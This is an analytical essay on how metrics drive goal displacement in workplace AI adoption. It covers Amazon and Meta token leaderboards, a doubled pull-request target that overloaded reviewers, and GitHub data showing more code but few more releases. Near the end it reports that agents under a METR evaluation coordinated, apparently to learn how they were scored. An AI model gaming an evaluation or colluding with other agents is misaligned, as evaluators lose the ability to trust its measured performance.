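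Sales rose by 7 per cent among salespeople in the branches that switched. This is surprisingly large, since dropping 26 pointless queries a month, at two minutes each, would save less than an hour. Salespeople may have cut back more than their colleagues, or the rush to fill the quota may have come just when they were trying to close deals. Branches that acted promptly on the memo may also have made other improvements then. Sales trends in the two groups of branches were similar beforehand, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. If the sales estimate is even roughly right, the case meets all four conditions of the test for goal displacement.

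### Ranking staff by tokens

Technology companies have tended to count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Employees who inflate their count are "tokenmaxxing". Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some staff ran an internal agent called MeshClaw just to use more tokens. Amazon had told employees that the counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several worried that managers were watching anyway. Ridgway would have expected staff to respond this way even to a measure meant only for information.

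Amazon closed its leaderboard in May 2026. The company said the leaderboard had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted that they had cheated, including one who cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by token use. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Fortune (2026) estimates that the top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost the company over $1.4 million, and reports that some employees kept agents working for hours to raise their totals. However, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive. This is one executive's impression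 of one engineer, but a ranking by tokens doesn't show whether a high total comes from productive work or from an agent left running overnight.

Some executives accept that employees will game AI-use rankings if the rankings get people to start using the tools. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) reports that May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, agreed that people could manipulate the ranking and that some of the use was worthless, but thought this was fine. The first-time users at the medical-device company are some evidence for her view. The argument is weaker once most employees have tried the tools, because by then the ranking mainly rewards volume.

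Several companies have since changed course. Amazon published guidelines in October that call token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" when managers detach them from results (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*). The guidelines also tell engineers that finding no use for AI in a task is "a finding, not a failing". But Amazon still considers careful use of these metrics appropriate (The Indian Express, *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*). Meta told its engineers that it won't use token counts to measure their impact, and a spokesperson said it had always judged people on their contributions (Digital Trends, *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*). Microsoft gave each division a token budget in July, which should limit waste but also gives divisions a reason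 to exaggerate how many tokens they need.

The reports about Amazon and Meta rely on accounts from a few employees, most of them anonymous. These accounts show that gaming happened, but only a study like Gong and colleagues' can show how much of the recorded AI use came from it.

### Twice as many changes to the code

Other employers set targets for what people produce with AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among those active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests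 rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

An engineer could double this number by splitting every change in two, so He and colleagues made four checks for gaming:

- Timing: gaming should have begun soon after the announcement and among everyone. Output changed little at that point, rose when each developer started using AI, and kept rising for months.
- Size: splitting would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61.
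- Type: new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, while routine maintenance only kept pace.
- Hours: extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

These checks are fairly convincing evidence against splitting. The check on size is weaker evidence of useful work, since an AI tool can make a change longer with almost no effort from the engineer. Some of the bug fixes may also have repaired faults in code that AI had written. He and colleagues accept that they haven't shown what the added code was worth. In their main estimate, AI use is associated with 1.46 times the previous output, which is a smaller gain than the headline figure. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

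Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews increased from about 19 to 84 per cent.

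This is a spillover, like the delays in the workshop example. Each merged pull request raises its author's count, but the company's measure leaves out the extra reviewing. This can happen without anyone gaming the target, because honest engineers who write twice as much code will also overload their reviewers. The harm to the product is uncertain. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, but the reversal rate doesn't capture faults that take months to appear. The company's monthly spending per developer on its main AI coding tool also rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

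### More code than finished software

Activity can also grow faster than results where no employer has set a target. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases.

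These developers had no common quota to meet, so gaming is an unlikely explanation. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to a bottleneck, since people still have to review the code and get it ready for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight and both start at 1, the corresponding formula for finished output is

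output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by 26 per cent.

More releases may not mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

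If commits nearly tripled after a manager set a target for them, but releases rose by less than a third, the programmers might be gaming the target, or there might be too few reviewers to check their work. To find out which, the manager could lower the target in some teams and add reviewers in others. If worthless commits disappear under the lower target, as pointless queries did at the medical-device company, people were probably gaming it. If releases increase in the teams with more reviewers, useful work had been waiting for review.

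### Striking incidents and missing comparisons

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents under evaluation had coordinated with one another, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. People publish incidents like this because they are striking, and have little reason to write up the many occasions when agents just did their work. Press reports about tokenmaxxing are selected in the same way, so neither kind of report can be used to estimate how often AI agents or employees serve a measure at the organisation's expense.

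Companies also rarely publish what happened without the agents or the target. Anthropic had vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and could have put Cash in charge of only some of them. Every branch of the medical-device company had a quota, so Gong and colleagues could compare a high quota with a lower one but not with none. The study by He and colleagues had a similar problem, because the software company gave all its engineers the same target on the same day. Amazon and Meta presumably know how far token use fell after the leaderboards closed, which would give a rough idea of how much of the use had depended on the ranking.
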